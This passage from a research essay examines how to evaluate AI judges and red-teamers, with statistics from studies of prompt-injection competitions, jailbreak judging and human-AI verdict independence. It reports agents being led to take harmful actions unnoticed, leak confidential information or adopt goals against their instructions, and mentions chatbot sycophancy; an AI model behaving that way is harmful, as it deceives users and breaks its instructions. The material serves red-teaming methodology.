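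Better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of highly accurate frontier models had a correlation of 0.56, and the models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing them with open-weight models gave the most accurate majority votes of the combinations tested. The paper proposes using a small set of items with trusted answers to choose between majority voting and its alternatives, since the best method depends on whether many judges share an error or only a few do.

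### Keeping human and AI verdicts independent

People and AI models also make some of the same mistakes, and showing people the AI's verdict first is likely to increase the overlap. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares that arrangement with one in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their verdict stands if they agree; otherwise a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's verdict, breaks the tie.

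The team used 10 existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgments on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. Independent judgment was more accurate than AI advice in all 10, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points.

The gain came from cases where the AI disagreed with the first person:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
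| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Person who saw the advice ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| Independent tiebreaker was right | 71% | 47% |

People mostly kept their own opinion whether the AI was right or wrong. They rejected 80% of the wrong advice and 66% of the right advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 if wrong advice is treated as the signal. They were too suspicious of the AI, while many raters in other studies were too trusting. One likely reason is that these people had formed their own view, whereas someone who can't judge an answer has little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

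When the AI was wrong, the tiebreakers, who judged independently, were about 12 points less accurate than the advised people. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the tiebreakers were more accurate overall. The advised people would be more accurate if the AI were wrong often enough.

It also depends on people having some skill. If a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the arrangement is right with probability

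h·a + h²·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 − h)

The formula's three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. If people are right 70% of the time (h) and the AI 80% (a), the combined verdict is right 83% of the time. In one of the data sets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula then gives about 70%, much worse than accepting the AI's verdict. Independent judgment did in fact do worse than AI advice in three versions of this task, in which the AI also gave explanations or other information.

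The comparison with AI advice is somewhat unfair, because the advised people worked alone, while this arrangement needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. Berger and colleagues also constructed the pairs afterward from people's separate judgments, so nobody has yet shown that the arrangement does as well in a working team. Compared with giving the first person AI advice, using a tiebreaker from the most accurate third raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points, but using one from the least accurate third lowered it by 1 to 3, so it makes sense to save the best raters for the disagreements.

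None of the 10 data sets involved rating a language model's output, but a developer could use the same arrangement with an AI judge. The rater and the judge would each have to give a verdict before seeing the other's. In Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene's *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), a chatbot's advice got worse as it picked up users' mistakes from the conversation. Giving users lessons on AI and prompting made the chatbot repeat their wrong rankings less often, but didn't stop their errors from spreading into its advice.

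When missing a flaw is much worse than a false alarm, letting a tiebreaker overrule a flag may be too lenient. A developer could instead review more closely every output that either the person or the AI flagged. Flaws that both miss would still get through, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the outputs that both accepted.

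## Who makes a good red-teamer?

A red-teamer has to provoke a failure and then recognize it, and some people can do only one of these. Someone who is good at thinking of unexpected questions might get a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose and not realize it is dangerous. A pharmacist would notice the dose at once, but might ask only sensible questions that the chatbot answers well.

For red-teamers who review their own conversations,

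failures found per hour = attempts per hour × share of attempts that provoke a failure × share of those failures that the red-teamer recognizes

Suppose the inventive questioner makes 20 attempts an hour, provokes a failure in 10% of them and recognizes 30% of the failures. The pharmacist makes 10 attempts an hour, provokes a failure in 5% and recognizes 90%. The questioner finds 0.6 failures an hour and the pharmacist 0.45, so together they find about one if each works for an hour. If the pharmacist instead spends that hour reading the questioner's 20 conversations, together they find 1.8.

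A developer can measure the last factor, a hit rate, with seeded items, as for any rater. Skill at provoking failures is harder to measure.

### Why a count of successes misleads

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed according to some judge. This rate depends heavily on the model under attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions without the user noticing. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

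Success rates also depend on the kind of failure a red-teamer tries to cause. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which describes a larger competition held in March and April 2025, reports average success rates of 17.1% for leaks of confidential information and 7.0% for making an agent adopt a goal that conflicts with its instructions. The rates also depend on the unit of counting. The paper reports an average success rate of 12.7% per session, but its roughly 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts work out to about 3.4% per attempt.

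More time also brings more successes. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of leveling off. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

Then someone or something has to decide what counts as a success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses from two models. On one model's 520 responses, the success rate was 1.9% according to one judge and 7.7% according to another. The first author also labeled every response by hand and counted 48 successes. Four of the judges compare with those labels as follows:

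| Automated judge | Successes it counted | Of the 48 labeled successes, caught | Share of its count that holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 69% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 60% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 22% |

OpenAI Moderation's total is the closest to 48, but fewer than a quarter of the successes it counted match the human labels. Many of its false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. The human labels may also be wrong, because they come from one person who could not always check claims about unfamiliar countries.

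Finally, a red-teamer can reuse one discovery many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but still found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks by one participant, across 21 scenarios and nine models. These attacks usefully show that a weakness is widespread, but they all exploit the same one. Contest prizes can encourage such repetition. The 2025 competition paid partly for the number and speed of successes, although it also rewarded people who were first to break a model.

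### Better measures

Three measures together give a fairer picture: distinct confirmed failures per hour, the share of a red-teamer's reports that hold up, and the number of kinds of harm they cover. Suppose two people each spend ten hours on the same model, with the same instructions and a list of eight kinds of harm:

| | Red-teamer P | Red-teamer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Successes reported | 60 | 15 |
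| Confirmed by independent reviewers | 45 | 12 |
| Distinct failures among those | 6 | 10 |
| Distinct confirmed failures per hour | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Share of reports that hold up | 75% | 80% |
| Kinds of harm covered | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

P has the higher raw count because 40 of its 45 confirmed reports are variations on one finding. Q does better on every other measure.

To count distinct failures, a developer needs a rule for merging reports. A sensible one is to merge two if the same fix would probably prevent both. Reviewers should also repeat each attempt several times and record how often it works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attempts on the same model, many did not work the second time. A failure that appears once in 20 tries can matter a great deal in a product with millions of users, but it is different from one that appears every time. Serious failures should also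 count for more than trivial ones, but none of the three measures accounts for severity.

The share of a red-teamer's reports that are correct depends on the target model as well as the person. Suppose someone reports 90% of the failures they provoke and 5% of the harmless responses. If 20% of their attempts provoke a failure, 82% of their reports will be correct. With the same judgment but a stronger model, where only 2% of attempts provoke a failure, the figure falls to 27%. The measure therefore compares people fairly only if they worked on the same model and provoked failures about equally often. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it, and about 13% of submissions passed. If there was no penalty for submitting doubtful cases, that rate doesn't show that participants were poor at recognizing failures.

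Researchers seldom measure how varied the attacks are. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 11 did. A developer assembling a team should also look at what each person finds that the others don't, because a red-teamer who repeats what teammates have already found adds little.

The overlap between two people even gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations:

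estimated total = failures found by the first × failures found by the second / failures found by both

If one person finds 20 failures, another independently finds 15, and five are the same, the estimated total is 60, of which the two have found 30. The true total is probably higher, because both people tend to find the easy failures, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

### Who finds the failures?

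In an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to behave badly. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. These counts don't measure success, and some workers inflated theirs by changing a word or two in a template. Most workers were paid by the batch of conversations, which rewarded speed.

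The researchers also estimated how effective each red-teamer was after adjusting for the model they had faced, and found that some were much better than others. But the estimate relied on scores from a reward model trained on the red-teamers' own choices of which reply was more harmful. Someone could therefore rank highly partly by provoking replies the group considered harmful.

People often disagreed about which attempts had worked. Three reviewers rated the success of 1,000 of the conversations from 0 to 4. Agreement among the reviewers and the original red-teamer, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamer. The last rise is small, but it suggests that red-teamers judge their own attempts somewhat differently from outsiders,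 which is a reason to have someone else confirm the results.

Dziemian and colleagues found an even more lopsided distribution. The top 50 participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. The paper attributes this to a small number of skilled participants, but persistence explains the figures at least as well. If the same 50 people led both rankings, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, around 3% of the time. They could still have been more skilled if they chose harder targets. A developer who wants to find many failures may reasonably hire persistent people, but shouldn't assume from their totals that they have a special talent.

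*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzes a ten-day contest with 11 set challenges, run by two security companies. One advantage of set challenges over open-ended red-teaming is that the organizers know how many there are to solve. Contestants also have little need to recognize success themselves, because the contest platform confirms each solution. Of the 217 people who solved at least one challenge, 213 solved the easiest and 74 the hardest.

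The paper describes a sharp divide between elite players and the rest, but part of the gap comes from which challenges players attempted. The typical active player solved ten of the 11 challenges, and 47 players never opened the hardest one. Of the 170 who did, 44% solved it. The paper also suggests that slow first solutions separate newcomers from experienced security practitioners. But of the 68 players who took more than a day from the start of the contest to solve anything, only 11 took that long after opening their first challenge, and most of the others had started late.

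None of these competitions shows which backgrounds produce good red-teamers. Bozdemir and colleagues worked from anonymized records, and Ganguli and colleagues could not compare demographic groups because their data was anonymous. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls its participants experts, but its results compare models and attacks rather than people.

Interview studies describe red-teamers' backgrounds but don't measure their performance. All 22 practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had studied computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The researchers invited people behind red-teaming datasets and code, many of them from universities, so this group probably underrepresents company staff. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 15 people with more varied jobs, including engineers, product managers and outsourced red-teamers, but only one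 was a subject specialist, in risk and crisis management. If these groups are at all typical, many red-teamers have the technical background to attack a model but not the knowledge to recognize a subtle medical or legal error.

### Does it help to belong to the group at risk?

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested provoking failures separately from recognizing them. In this Google DeepMind study, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying in each one to make it break a particular rule. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both, and about half of these red-teamers belonged to the group they were given. Other people, some of whom belonged to the targeted group, then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule.

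| | Members of the group | Non-members | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who flagged hate speech | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Raters who flagged stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Red-teamers' success in breaking the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Red-teamers' success in breaking any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Membership made a clear difference only to judgments of hate speech, but the results don't rule out an effect on provoking failures. For the assigned rule, they are compatible with members doing anywhere from about nine percentage points worse to three points better.

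Weidinger and colleagues describe the members' ratings as more sensitive, but without a ground truth, we can't tell whether the extra flags were correct or false alarms. The raters' written reasons suggest that the two groups differed in more than strictness and were partly applying different standards. Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Non-members seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

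There is a case for choosing members of a community even without evidence that they have higher sensitivity. Coyne would ask a community's members what offends them, because a majority vote among outsiders could hide their views. When two raters disagreed widely, Weidinger and colleagues also asked a third person for an opinion and showed them both raters' reasons. This revealed disputes that a vote would have hidden, such as whether a fictional story about prejudice promotes it.

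More recent work leaves the question of who should red-team largely open. Feffer and colleagues' review found that participants range from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, but the paper's experiments used only an AI attacker and varied its instructions. Across 22,500 attacks, success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they defined the harm. People may respond to instructions differently than the AI did, but this is another reason to compare red-teamers only when they have the same instructions.

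### Specialists, security professionals and ordinary users

Subject specialists are best placed to find failures that take knowledge to recognize. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their crowdworkers could tell whether answers about weapons or illegal drugs were accurate enough to be dangerous. The models had also learned partly from computer code, but no crowdworker tried to make them write a harmful program, and the researchers thought that more domain experts might have done so. Specialists may therefore also help provoke failures, because they know what to ask, but the evidence for this is one gap in one data set. Specialists' judgment is also reliable only in fields that offer valid cues and prompt feedback.

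Security professionals are used to looking for ways around a system's rules, so they are natural candidates to find agents that leak records or act without permission. A program can often check whether such a failure happened, so the red-teamer's own ability to recognize it matters less. Contests like the one Bozdemir and colleagues studied resemble this work, but success in them is weak evidence that someone would notice bad advice to a distressed user.

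Ordinary users are well placed to find failures that arise in everyday use. Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from three red-teaming projects with real conversations that users had flagged for bad chatbot behavior. They used a computer to sort all the conversations into 20 groups by similarity. One group, mostly requests for advice and recommendations, contained 30% of the flagged conversations but only 0.4% to 1.3% of those from each red-teaming project. The projects used different models and had different aims, and some flagged replies may have been merely unhelpful. Still, red-teamers seem to spend little time on the problems users encounter most often.

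Users can't report failures they don't notice, such as a confident wrong answer about tax law, and are unlikely to report ones they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Developers could have specialists read a sample of ordinary conversations, including ones nobody complained about.

None of these studies had specialists, security professionals and ordinary users red-team the same model for the same number of hours. A useful experiment would do that, keep every conversation, and have independent reviewers check each one for failures, including failures the red-teamers didn't report. Researchers could then compare how often each group provoked a failure and how often they noticed it.
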